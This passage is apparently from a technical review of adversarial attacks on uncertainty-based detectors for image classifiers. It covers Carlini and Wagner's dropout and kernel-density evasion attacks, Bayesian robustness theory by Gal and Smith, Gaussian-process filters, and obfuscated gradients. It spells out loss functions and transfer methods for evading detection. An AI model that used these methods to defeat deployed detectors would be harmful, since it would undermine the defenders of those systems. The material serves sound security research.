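Carlini and Wagner then dropped the uncertainty score from the loss. The score is low whenever all the passes make nearly the same prediction, so they aimed for that agreement directly, using logits.

A detector that uses dropout is harder to attack than a fixed defence. Carlini and Wagner also studied a defence that blurs each image with a $3 \times 3$ average before classifying it. The blur acts as an extra first layer, so they attacked the blur and the network together, and needed no more distortion than without the blur. Dropout leaves no single network to attack, because even an attacker who knows every weight cannot know which units will be off when the defender runs the detector.

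Their solution was to sample $K$ sets of switched-off units and hold them fixed, which gives $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1, \ldots, Z_K$. If an image makes all of them predict the target class and $K$ is large enough, a new random pass will very probably predict it too. The loss adds up the hinge losses of the individual networks:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

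The rest of the L2 attack stays the same. Carlini and Wagner call this loss an average, but the formula is a sum. The two differ only by a factor of $K$, so rescaling $c$ makes them equivalent. Carlini and Wagner did not state which value of $K$ they used.

The cap at $-\kappa$ limits how much the networks that are already fooled can offset those that are not. The margin here is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, so it is negative when the target class is winning. For example, suppose $\kappa = 0$ and three networks have margins of $-4$, $-3$ and $+2$. Without the cap, the margins add up to $-5$, which looks like success even though the third network still favors another class. With the cap, the first two networks contribute 0 and the third contributes 2, so the loss is 2 and the search continues.

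The cap also changes the direction of the search. A step that moved the margins to $-7$, $-6$ and $+3$ would improve the uncapped sum from $-5$ to $-10$, even though the third network would be further from predicting the target. The capped loss would rise from 2 to 3. At $\kappa = 0$, networks that already predict the target contribute no gradient, so the gradient comes only from the one that does not. Because the loss uses logits, each reduction of 1 in that network's margin lowers the loss by 1, whether the margin starts at 10 or at 1.

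The detector can flag an image even when every pass predicts the same wrong class. In a two-class problem, if half the passes give that class a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.6, the variance is 0.061 and the detector flags the image. The attacker can avoid this by raising $\kappa$. If the target leads every other class by at least 5 logits in each pass of a ten-class network, each pass gives it a probability of at least 0.94, and the variance cannot exceed about 0.004, a fifth of the threshold. The attacker can therefore evade the detector using a loss that does not include the detector's score.

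With $\kappa$ above 0, a negative total no longer guarantees that every network predicts the target. At $\kappa = 5$, margins of $-5$, $-5$ and $+2$ give a loss of $-8$, even though the third network does not predict the target. Each network contributes at least $-\kappa$, so only a total below $-(K-1)\kappa$, which is $-10$ here, guarantees that all of them do.

### The cost of evading dropout detection

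The new attack evaded the dropout detector 98% of the time. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion was 3.68, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner said was about five times the baseline.

A plot in the first version of their paper, from May 2017, shows that these adversarial images had lower uncertainty on average than the originals. Lowering the threshold would therefore not fix the detector, since it would tend to reject natural images at least as often as adversarial ones.

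Tests with unaware attackers had left open whether adversarial examples with low dropout variance exist. These results show that they do, and that gradient descent can find them. These examples are further from the original image than the nearest adversarial examples, so the hypothesis behind the detector was partly right. The smallest change that fools the classifier often does make the dropout networks disagree, but an attacker can change the image further until the networks agree.

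Whether a person would notice the additional change depends on the dataset. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 distortion of 3.68 corresponds to a typical change of about 13% of the brightness range per pixel, up from 7% at the baseline. Carlini described this as close to the level that people can perceive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a distortion of 1.1 corresponds to a typical change of about 2% per value, which he called entirely imperceptible.

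### Attacking without the detector's parameters

The attack also worked for an attacker with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner repeated their MNIST transfer test with two models that used dropout detection. Without modification, 90% of the examples transferred. They raised this to 98% by allowing 15% more distortion, which brought the mean distortion to 4.23.

| Defence on MNIST | Attacker's knowledge | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
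|---|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect | Not stated | 2.05 |
| Dropout variance | Perfect | 98% | 3.68 |
| Dropout variance | Limited | 90% | 3.68 |
| Dropout variance | Limited | 98% | 4.23 |
| None | Limited | 98% | 5.1 |

The attack has a high transfer rate because an image that fools many random versions of one network does not depend on the quirks of any of them, so it is likely to fool a separately trained network as well. Even an attacker with perfect knowledge of a dropout detector has to solve something close to a transfer problem, because the defender's passes will use combinations of units that the attacker did not sample during the search.

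Carlini considered this a strength of the detector. An attacker normally benefits greatly from knowing a model's parameters, but against dropout the advantage shrinks to about 15% in distortion. He explained the large increase on CIFAR-10 similarly, noting that transferable examples on that dataset need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones.

The bottom row of the table complicates this argument. Transfer between two undefended networks took a distortion of 5.1, more than the 4.23 needed against networks with the dropout detector. The detector may have done nothing to hinder an attacker who lacked its parameters, but the two figures come from different attacks. The 5.1 came from the standard attack, and optimising over many dropout networks may be a better way to make transferable examples. Carlini and Wagner did not report how much distortion the new attack would need to transfer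 between two undefended networks.

### The attack on kernel density

The density score, which flags images whose activations have few close neighbours in the predicted class, needed a different attack. On CIFAR-10 the standard L2 attack already defeated it, so Carlini and Wagner designed an adaptive attack only for MNIST. They added a second loss term that penalises low density:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \left(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\right)$$

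with

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log(\mathrm{KDE}(x')) - \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{KDE}(x')$ is the kernel density estimate, and $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log(\mathrm{KDE})$ over the training set. The new term is zero when the altered image has a higher density than half the training images. A threshold strict enough to flag such an image would also flag about half the training images.

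According to the first version of the paper, all its attacks aim to make detection no better than random guessing, even for a defender who tolerates false positives on 50% of natural images. This standard is demanding because a real defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, which would make evasion easier.

Taking the logarithm gives the loss a useful gradient even where the density is almost zero. A training image at distance $3\sigma$ adds almost nothing to the density, but the negative logarithm of its contribution is 9, compared with 1 at distance $\sigma$.

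The attack runs in two phases. The first is the standard L2 attack, which produces an image that fools the classifier but usually has too low a density. The second starts from that image and uses gradient descent to minimise the full loss, including the density term. Using two phases lets the attacker choose one value of $c$ for changing the predicted class and another for escaping detection. To save computation, Carlini and Wagner used 100 random training images, less than 5% of the total, to estimate the density during the search.

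The resulting examples evaded the detector at a mean distortion of 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. The attacker did not need to know the defender's data. The attack succeeded at the same distortion when the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker built a separate density estimate from the remaining 5%.

Carlini and Wagner suspected that density estimation works on MNIST because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares hidden-layer activations. Earlier work had found a closely related kernel method effective against adversarial examples on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the advantage disappears on CIFAR-10, and suggested further research into this.

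Carlini and Wagner attacked each score separately and reported no result for Feinman and colleagues' combined detector. An attacker could add the density term to the loss over dropout networks, since both are differentiable and evading one score does not prevent evading the other. The combined attack would need at least as much distortion as the harder of the two separate attacks, but Carlini and Wagner did not measure how much more.

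### How dropout compared with the other detectors

The paper calls 3.68 the largest distortion that any of its defences required, but its own figure for kernel density on MNIST is 3.81. The mistake probably matters little in practice, because the two figures differ by less than 4%, but it does affect the ranking. The May version names dropout as the most effective defence on MNIST, whereas the revised discussion names kernel density. Carlini's dissertation contains both the revised ranking and the claim about 3.68.

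The evidence for dropout comes from CIFAR-10, where it raised the distortion needed to evade detection about fivefold, according to the revised text. The summary table in the May version lists an increase of only 95%, but even that would put dropout well ahead of the other detectors. Three detectors that train the network to recognise adversarial examples, or attach a second network to do so, raised the distortion by at most 34%. Kernel density and the methods based on principal components, a statistical test and blurring did not raise it at all.

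Carlini called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. He reasoned that dropout makes an attack about as hard as producing transferable examples, so a defender who could prevent transfer might be able to detect adversarial examples. Nobody knew how to prevent transfer, and he and Wagner had used it to defeat the detectors without knowing their parameters.

How much the fivefold increase in distortion matters depends on what limits the attacker. If the changes only have to go unnoticed by people, the detector failed on CIFAR-10, because the altered images still looked the same as the originals. If the attacker must stay within a small fixed distortion, dropout could stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed. Carlini and Wagner searched for the least distortion that evades the detector and reported its mean, so their results do not give the detection rate at any fixed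 limit.

Later researchers interpreted the result differently. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, lists dropout uncertainty as a detector that attackers can circumvent by optimising over the sampled networks. *APRICOT* (2019), which presents a dataset of physical attacks on object detectors, cites Carlini and Wagner for the view that dropout uncertainty is harder to circumvent. It adapts dropout uncertainty to recognise detections caused by adversarial patches. Uncertainty alone did nearly as well as uncertainty combined with density. *APRICOT* suggests that uncertainty worked because many of the patches failed to produce their intended class and left the detections near decision boundaries. This would not hold for an adaptive attacker, who can push the prediction away from the boundary.

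### Rules for evaluating a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended by advising researchers not to test new defences only against the fast gradient sign method or the saliency map attack, since most of the detectors that caught these failed against stronger attacks. In their view, Goodfellow and his co-authors had designed the fast gradient sign method to show that networks behave linearly, not to produce high-quality adversarial examples. Feinman and colleagues had also tested their detector against iterative attacks and a version of Carlini and Wagner's own attack.

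Carlini and Wagner also asked for tests on more than MNIST, where a detector can succeed for reasons that don't apply to adversarial examples in general. One detector in the study used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ordered by how much they vary in the data. The patterns that vary least contributed unusually strongly to adversarial MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns mostly describe border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural MNIST images and slightly above zero in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where images have no blank border.

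They recommended reporting true and false positive rates instead of accuracy. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags natural images, or useless if it flags many of them. They suggested reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the full ROC curve. The areas under the curve that Feinman and colleagues had reported as their main results do not meet this standard.

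Carlini and Wagner could not get source code for seven of the ten detectors, even after contacting the researchers, so they rebuilt those seven before testing them. They asked others to publish their code and released their own on a page called *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

The most important rule for uncertainty detectors is that a defender must test against an attacker who knows about the detector, using a strong iterative attack on a loss that covers both classifier and detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt followed this rule, yet 60% of the examples were still detected. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that dropout detection withstands a perfect-knowledge attack. The attack that reached 98% success against the same network and detector differed only in its loss function.

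## 2018: better Bayesian inference as a remedy, and an attack on it

Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout detection could have succeeded because uncertainty is a poor basis for detecting adversarial examples, or because dropout is a poor way to measure uncertainty. Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford argued for the second explanation in two 2018 papers. Dropout approximates the posterior crudely, so a dropout network can give low uncertainty where exact Bayesian inference would give high uncertainty, and an attacker can exploit the difference. If that is the whole problem, better inference should make networks harder to fool, even if they aren't designed to resist attacks.

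### Mutual information and ambiguous images

Smith and Gal preferred mutual information to predictive entropy because an ambiguous but harmless image has high entropy. They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first averages two digits pixel by pixel, which produces two faint, superimposed digits unlike anything in the training data. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Blending the compressed versions of two digits and decoding the result gives an image closer to a badly handwritten digit.

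Predictive entropy rose wherever the class was unclear, in both kinds of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's blends and peaked on the pixel blends. Smith and Gal found the same difference in 3,000 halfway blends of digits from different classes. Mutual information therefore better indicated whether an image resembled the training data, which is what a detector needs if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. However, no attacker made these images, and an image optimised for a confident wrong answer may behave differently from a blend.

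### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

Smith and Gal also used an autoencoder to map a dropout network's uncertainty. The autoencoder reduced each image to two numbers, so every point on a plane decoded to an image, and they could shade the plane by mutual information. The map looked reasonable near the training data. Further away it had what they called holes, regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network was very confident, classifying one of them as a 2.

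They blamed variational inference, which tends to find one group of plausible networks and miss the others. As a remedy, they suggested training an ensemble of dropout networks from different random starting weights, hoping that each would settle in a different group, and pooling all the passes. Even a small ensemble filled some of the holes. They warned that this works well only if the posterior consists of several groups of about equal probability and training reaches each of them about equally often.

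The map covers very little of image space, because the plane contains only the images the autoencoder can produce from two numbers. A digit with a slight adversarial change will usually lie off this plane, so a map without holes would not show that the network is uncertain about adversarial examples.

### Cats and dogs

Defences that work on MNIST often fail on other data, so Smith and Gal also tested photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a large image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. The earlier layers had no dropout, so the 20 passes used for each prediction shared the same features and differed only in which ones reached the output layer. An adversarial change that corrupts those features therefore affects every pass.

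The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of natural photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise. Smith and Gal generated the adversarial images with a one-step gradient attack, the iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues, and the momentum iterative method, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps and won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each score. $\epsilon$ is the L-infinity limit on the perturbation, presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

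| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Labels changed, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, $\epsilon = 5$ | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| One-step, $\epsilon = 10$ | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |
| Iterative, $\epsilon = 5$ | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| Iterative, $\epsilon = 10$ | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| Momentum, $\epsilon = 5$ | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
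| Momentum, $\epsilon = 10$ | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |

In 2024, Feng and colleagues reported errors in the code behind these published figures. If the figures are taken at face value, mutual information was the only useful score, and it was a weak one. Against the iterative attack at $\epsilon = 5$, a random adversarial image had higher mutual information than a random benign one 73% of the time. Against the one-step attack, counting only the images that changed the predicted label, this happened just under half the time, which is no better than chance.

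Entropy with dropout on did much worse than chance, because the network was more confident about adversarial photographs than about natural ones. A detector that flagged low entropy would have had an area of about 0.95 against the momentum attack, well above the area for mutual information. An attacker could avoid such a detector by stopping closer to the decision boundary, where the network is less confident.

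The attacks on the dropout network accounted for the dropout, but none tried to lower mutual information. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and zero knowledge of the detector. Smith and Gal did not present dropout alone as a convincing defence, and they conceded that white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, still succeeded with changes too small for people to notice.

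They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their results do not support this. With dropout on, the iterative attack at $\epsilon = 5$ changed the label of 90.0% of images, compared with 75.7% with dropout off. Turning dropout on made this network less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of the gap.

### A theorem about idealised networks

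The companion paper lists the same two researchers in the opposite order. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what would happen if inference were perfect. They defined an adversarial example as either of two things:

- an input far from the training data that the model nevertheless classifies with high confidence;
- a slightly changed version of a confidently classified input that the model confidently assigns to a different class.

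A wrong prediction with low confidence does not count under this definition, since a detector could reject it.

The proof covers two classes and a model whose averaged probability for class one, $p(x)$, changes continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if $p(x)$ is above $1 - \epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, and Gal and Smith suggest $\epsilon = 0.1$. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the distortion limit of an attack. They assume that no training image carries both labels, and say that the proof extends easily to ambiguous data and more classes.

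The model must meet two conditions. First, its architecture must have all the invariances of the data. For example, if moving a digit sideways never changes its label, it must not change the network's output either. Second, every network in the posterior must give a probability of exactly 1 to the training images of class one and exactly 0 to those of class zero. Because of the invariances, each network then gives the same probabilities to every transformation of those images that preserves their labels.

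Second, the model must become uncertain quickly enough away from these points. Since $p(x)$ is continuous, each training image and each transformed copy has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and keeps the same class. Outside these balls, the mutual information $I(x)$ must exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this entropy is 0.47 bits.

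The proof then considers where an input can lie. If it is inside a ball, the model gives it the label of the training image at the centre, and Gal and Smith count that prediction as correct. If it is outside every ball, predictive entropy must be high as well, because it is never smaller than mutual information:

$$H(p(x)) \geq I(x) > H(\epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a prediction with entropy above 0.47 bits must have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so it cannot be confident. Every input is therefore either classified correctly or given an uncertain prediction, and is not an adversarial example in either case.

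The condition on invariances answers an objection to the off-manifold hypothesis. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, one per class. They still found adversarial examples on the spheres, where uncertainty about off-manifold inputs would not help. Gal and Smith replied that a network with rotation invariance built in needs only one training point from each sphere, because every other point on the sphere is a rotation of it.

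They used the same example to show why both conditions matter. A Bayesian network without the rotation invariance would have no adversarial examples on the spheres, but it would reject nearly every point there as unfamiliar. An ordinary network with the invariance would classify both spheres correctly but could be confidently wrong far from them.

The condition on uncertainty is too strict for any continuous model to meet as written. Inside the balls around images of class one, $p(x)$ is above 0.9, so by continuity it is at least 0.9 at their edge. Predictive entropy there is at most 0.47 bits, and mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, but the condition requires more than 0.47 bits.

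Requiring "at least" 0.47 bits would remove the contradiction and leave the proof intact. Even then, all the entropy at the edge would have to come from disagreement between networks, which happens only if 90% of the posterior gives class one a probability of exactly 1 and the other 10% gives it exactly 0. A softmax never reaches these values. Gal and Smith did not claim that an idealised network exists, and left it to experiments to show whether real networks come close.

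### Near-exact inference on synthetic digits

Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the closest approach to perfect inference. To check whether uncertainty follows the true probability density of the images, they also needed images whose density they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, placed a small Gaussian bump on the two-number code of each image of a 0, 1 or 4, and added up the bumps to get a density over the plane of codes. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into a training set called Manifold MNIST. Some of the images were ambiguous, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

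In attacks on an ordinary network trained on these images, the density of the attacked images fell as they became adversarial, even while they still resembled the originals. The Monte Carlo network's mutual information correlated strongly with density over a grid of points on the plane, as the theory predicts.

They then ran the untargeted momentum attack against both networks. For the Bayesian network, they drew a new sample from the posterior for every gradient step. As a control, they added noise of the same size.

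| Network | L-infinity limit | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At a limit of 0.2, the attack changed labels more often than noise did, by 94 percentage points on the ordinary network but only 9 on the Bayesian one. The ordinary network also gave its wrong answers with almost complete confidence, while the Bayesian network's entropy rose.

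However, noise at the higher limit changed 23% of the Bayesian network's labels, compared with 3% of the ordinary network's. It also raised the Bayesian network's entropy nearly as much as the attack did, so entropy alone would hardly have distinguished noisy inputs from attacked ones, as in Rawat and colleagues' tests.

The attack was also a weak test of detection. It had no term for uncertainty and no target class, and each step followed the gradient of a single sampled network. Carlini and Wagner had beaten dropout by holding many sampled networks fixed and searching for an image that fooled them all. Gal and Smith's experiment does not show whether such a search would also work on samples from a nearly exact posterior.

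### Where real networks fall short

Gal and Smith compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on the original MNIST and found places where dropout's mutual information was zero but the HMC network's was not. They exploited these places in an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker compresses a set of images to points on a plane, lays a grid over it, and measures the model's uncertainty about the image at each grid point. The attacker then takes the points where uncertainty is low, picks those furthest from any training image, and decodes them.

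This produced meaningless images that a dropout network classified with a probability above 0.9 in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack. The sample was only 15 images. The results confirm that a dropout network can classify meaningless images with high confidence, but the attack doesn't make slight changes to a particular photograph, which is what an attacker usually wants to do.

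Ensembles helped somewhat. At an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the momentum attack changed 37% of labels for one dropout network on MNIST and 26% for an ensemble of four. At 0.175, it changed 91% and 79%. On the cat and dog images, an ensemble of five raised the area under the ROC curve for mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77. This test used a different network from the one in the earlier study, and again the attack did not try to lower mutual information.

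Gal and Smith concluded that real networks mainly fail to meet the condition on uncertainty, because approximate inference does not increase uncertainty fast enough as inputs move away from the data. In their maps, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo left no holes where uncertainty was wrongly low, but it is too slow for practical use. They were less worried about invariances, since convolutional networks generalise well to new images and their dropout network had over 99% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They admitted, though, that for real data it is very hard even to list the transformations that leave a label unchanged.

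High test accuracy is also weak evidence that a network will handle an attacker's inputs correctly. It shows that the network handles images drawn at random from the data distribution, but an attacker looks for inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

### Gaussian processes behind a simple threshold

A Gaussian process offers another test of the argument, because a Bayesian network with one hidden layer turns into a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. Its uncertainty comes from a formula instead of a sample of networks, although classification still needs some approximation. The user chooses a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two inputs are, commonly

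$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let $K$ hold the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ those between a new input $x_*$ and each training input, and $y$ the values that the model fits to the training labels. The mean and variance at $x_*$ are

$$\mu = k_*^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2 = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*$$

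The sign of the mean gives the class, and another function turns the mean and variance into a probability. The variance depends only on how close the input is to training data, regardless of that data's labels.

For example, take $\ell = 1$ and two training points five units apart, with values $+1$ and $-1$. Halfway between them, the mean is 0 and the variance is almost 1, the maximum. Half a unit from either point, the variance is only 0.22, and the mean is 0.88 near the first point and $-0.88$ near the second. An attacker who moves an input from one point to the other has to pass through an uncertain region, but the variance is no higher at the end than at the start.

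*How Wrong Am I?*, a 2017 study, added a filter to such a classifier that rejected any input whose mean or variance fell outside the range covering 95% of benign test data. The study tested it on four binary classification tasks: spam detection, malicious PDF detection, and the MNIST pairs 1 against 9 and 3 against 8. The attacks targeted the Gaussian process itself or other models trained on the same data. The table gives the share of inputs the filter rejected, as a range where the results varied with the model attacked.

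| Task | Benign inputs | Gradient sign, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gradient sign, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 5.6–44.6% | 89–100% | 0–0.2% |
| MNIST, 1 against 9 | 8.9% | 3.5–9.0% | 48–100% | 0–0.2% |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.4% | 0–4.8% | 0–0.05% | 0% |
| Malware | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The filter caught nearly all the spam examples with large changes, and many of the 1s and 9s with large changes. On malware, it rejected 11% of benign files but none of the gradient sign examples shown. It also rejected almost none of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and fewer of them than of the benign spam data or the benign 1s and 9s.

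These rates include altered inputs that the Gaussian process still classified correctly. On 1 against 9, it correctly classified 99.8% of the L2 examples made for an ordinary neural network, so there were few errors for the filter to reject. On 3 against 8, it misclassified nearly half of the L2 examples, and the filter rejected none of them. *How Wrong Am I?* suggests a link with the kernel, which measures similarity by L2 distance, the distance that the attack keeps small. The paper leaves adaptive attackers to later research.

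### Searching for confident errors with low uncertainty

The same four researchers followed up with an adaptive attack. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, began with a similar filter that took its limits from held-out benign data. Counting a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defender, the filter was generally over 90% accurate against existing attacks, although this fell to around 36% for some attacks on spam. To check whether the result gave a false sense of security, they searched for what they called high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples:

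$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & \|\delta\|_2 \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \text{confidence in the wrong class at } x + \delta > 0.95, \\ & \sigma^2(x + \delta) \leq \sigma^2(x) \end{aligned}$$

The variance constraint makes the attack independent of the defender's threshold. A detector that rejects inputs above some variance must accept the altered version if it accepts the original. A filter that also has a lower limit, like the one Grosse and colleagues built, might still flag an input whose variance had become unusually low.

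The attack succeeded on 93% of inputs in the 3-versus-8 task and on every input in the other three tasks. Grosse and colleagues also reported that the size of the change varied little within each task, with a variance below 1.0.

They also ran the search without the variance constraint. The resulting examples often had higher uncertainty than the originals, so the constraint did affect the result. But except on 3 against 8, it changed the mean distortion by no more than 1, compared with totals of 47.4 on 1 against 9 and 39.5 on malware. Judging from the formulas, the difference may be small because an input has to move closer to the wrong class's training data for the model to become confident in that class, and moving closer tends to lower the variance anyway.

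The distortions are hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues call them L2 distances, but an MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1 cannot change by more than 28 in L2 distance. Their formula for L2 adds up the absolute changes. If they used that formula, 47.4 is an average change of about 6% of the brightness range per pixel, and the true L2 distortion would be between 1.7 and 6.9. That range includes the 3.68 that Carlini and Wagner needed against dropout.

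The altered digits shown in the paper still look like their original class, but each is the least-changed example from its class. Most malware features are binary, so minimising L2 distance can also produce fractional values that no real file would have.

The examples transferred well to other models, including a Bayesian neural network that the attacker had not used. This network misclassified about 95% of them on 1 against 9 and on malware, about 90% on spam and about 80% on 3 against 8. Its confidence was high for many of these errors and low for some of the examples it classified correctly, so a confidence threshold would have let many errors through and rejected some correct predictions.

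Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Grosse and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make examples on an ordinary neural network, but raising the attack's confidence parameter $\kappa$ to as high as 80 did not consistently make the Gaussian process more confident or less accurate. An attacker therefore gains little against a Bayesian model from high softmax confidence alone, and does much better by optimising against a Bayesian model, even one that is not the defender's.

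All four tasks had two classes, so the attacker never had to get an input classified as one particular wrong class among many. The experiments also don't show how well the attack would work on larger image datasets, where researchers rarely use Gaussian processes on raw pixels.

### Whether the attack refutes the theorem

Grosse and colleagues wrote that their results contradict claims that principled model uncertainty is more robust or harder to attack. The results do count against the practical hope behind Smith and Gal's work, that filling the holes would be enough. A Gaussian process averages over infinitely many functions, and in Grosse and colleagues' plots its uncertainty grew smoothly with distance from the data, yet the attack still found confident errors that were no more uncertain than the original inputs.

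These results do not contradict the theorem, because the Gaussian processes did not meet its conditions. Their kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so even moving a digit slightly sideways changes its similarity to the training images. The Gaussian processes also misclassified 7.3% of benign emails and 3.3% of benign 3s and 8s. Gal and Smith had warned that not every Gaussian process would be robust, since uncertainty can grow too slowly with some kernels.

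The attack does draw attention to a weak step in the proof, where any prediction inside a ball counts as correct. The size of a ball depends on how fast the model's output changes, not on what people see. Suppose an attacker alters a 9 slightly, so that it still looks like a 9 but falls inside the ball around a training image of a 1. The model confidently calls it a 1, and under the proof that counts as correct. The model is uncertain in the region between the 9's original ball and the ball around the 1, but the attacker can move the image all the way across that region.

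Whether the theorem excludes this case depends on how one reads the condition on invariances, which covers every transformation that leaves the label unchanged. A person would say the slight change to the 9 leaves its label unchanged. If the condition includes such changes, it assumes the robustness the theorem is supposed to prove. If it leaves them out because the altered image lies outside the data distribution, the proof does not rule out that the image falls in the wrong ball.

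On the second reading, even perfect inference would not be enough. The defender would also need a model whose measure of similarity matches human judgement. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network was either group's closest approximation to the idealised model, and neither group tried an attack on it that also kept uncertainty low.

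## 2018 to 2022: attacking a classifier and its detector together

An attacker facing an uncertainty detector must find one small change to the input that produces both a wrong label and a low uncertainty score. When Carlini and Wagner first tried this against a dropout detector, it still caught 60% of their examples, but a better loss function later evaded it almost every time. Between 2018 and 2022, three papers explained why such attacks fail and how to fix them, and a fourth proved that detecting adversarial examples is, in one sense, about as hard as classifying them correctly. None of the four attacked a detector that scores dropout or Bayesian uncertainty. But many of the defences they attacked were random, like dropout, or added a second test to a classifier, so the methods also apply to uncertainty detectors, though the numerical results may not.

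### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design leaves a gradient-based attack without a useful direction to follow. They called this effect obfuscated gradients and found three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step with no derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable.
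- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

Dropout detection produces gradients of the second kind, which vary randomly from run to run. For the first kind, where the gradient is missing or incorrect, Athalye and his co-authors ran the defence normally to get its output, but replaced the step that caused the problem with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient.

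"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) tested nine defences presented at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations as robust to an attacker who can see inside the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and the attacks did not refute their claimed robustness.

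Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence has disrupted the search for adversarial examples instead of removing them. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or gradient-free attacks better than gradient-based ones. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient descent misses. Success may stop rising as the attacker allows more distortion, or stay below 100% with no limit on distortion, even though the attacker could then replace the image with a different one. By this last sign, Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout was a failed search, because their L2 attack has no fixed limit on distortion.

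Ma and colleagues' detector, which uses distances to neighbouring data points, shows the same sign. They had tested it with an adaptive attack that added a detection term to the loss, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed this failure to the gradient, which shows how to change the distances to an input's current nearest neighbours but doesn't account for the neighbours changing as the input moves. They dropped the detection term and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone. The detector passed 97% of these as benign, compared with 98% of natural images, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 2% at an L-infinity limit of 0.015. Their summary table gives 5% at the larger limit of 0.031, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

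### Expectation over transformation

The remedy for stochastic gradients is to optimise the average behaviour of the random model. This method, expectation over transformation, began as a way to make adversarial examples that survive random changes to an image. Let $F(x; r)$ be the class probabilities that the model outputs when its random choices are $r$, and $\bar{F}(x)$ their average over all possible choices. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $n$ random runs:

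$$\nabla_x \bar{F}(x) \approx \frac{\nabla_x F(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x F(x; r_n)}{n}$$

After each step, the attacker draws $n$ new sets of random choices. Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss over $K$ dropout networks has the same purpose, but uses the same $K$ networks throughout the search.

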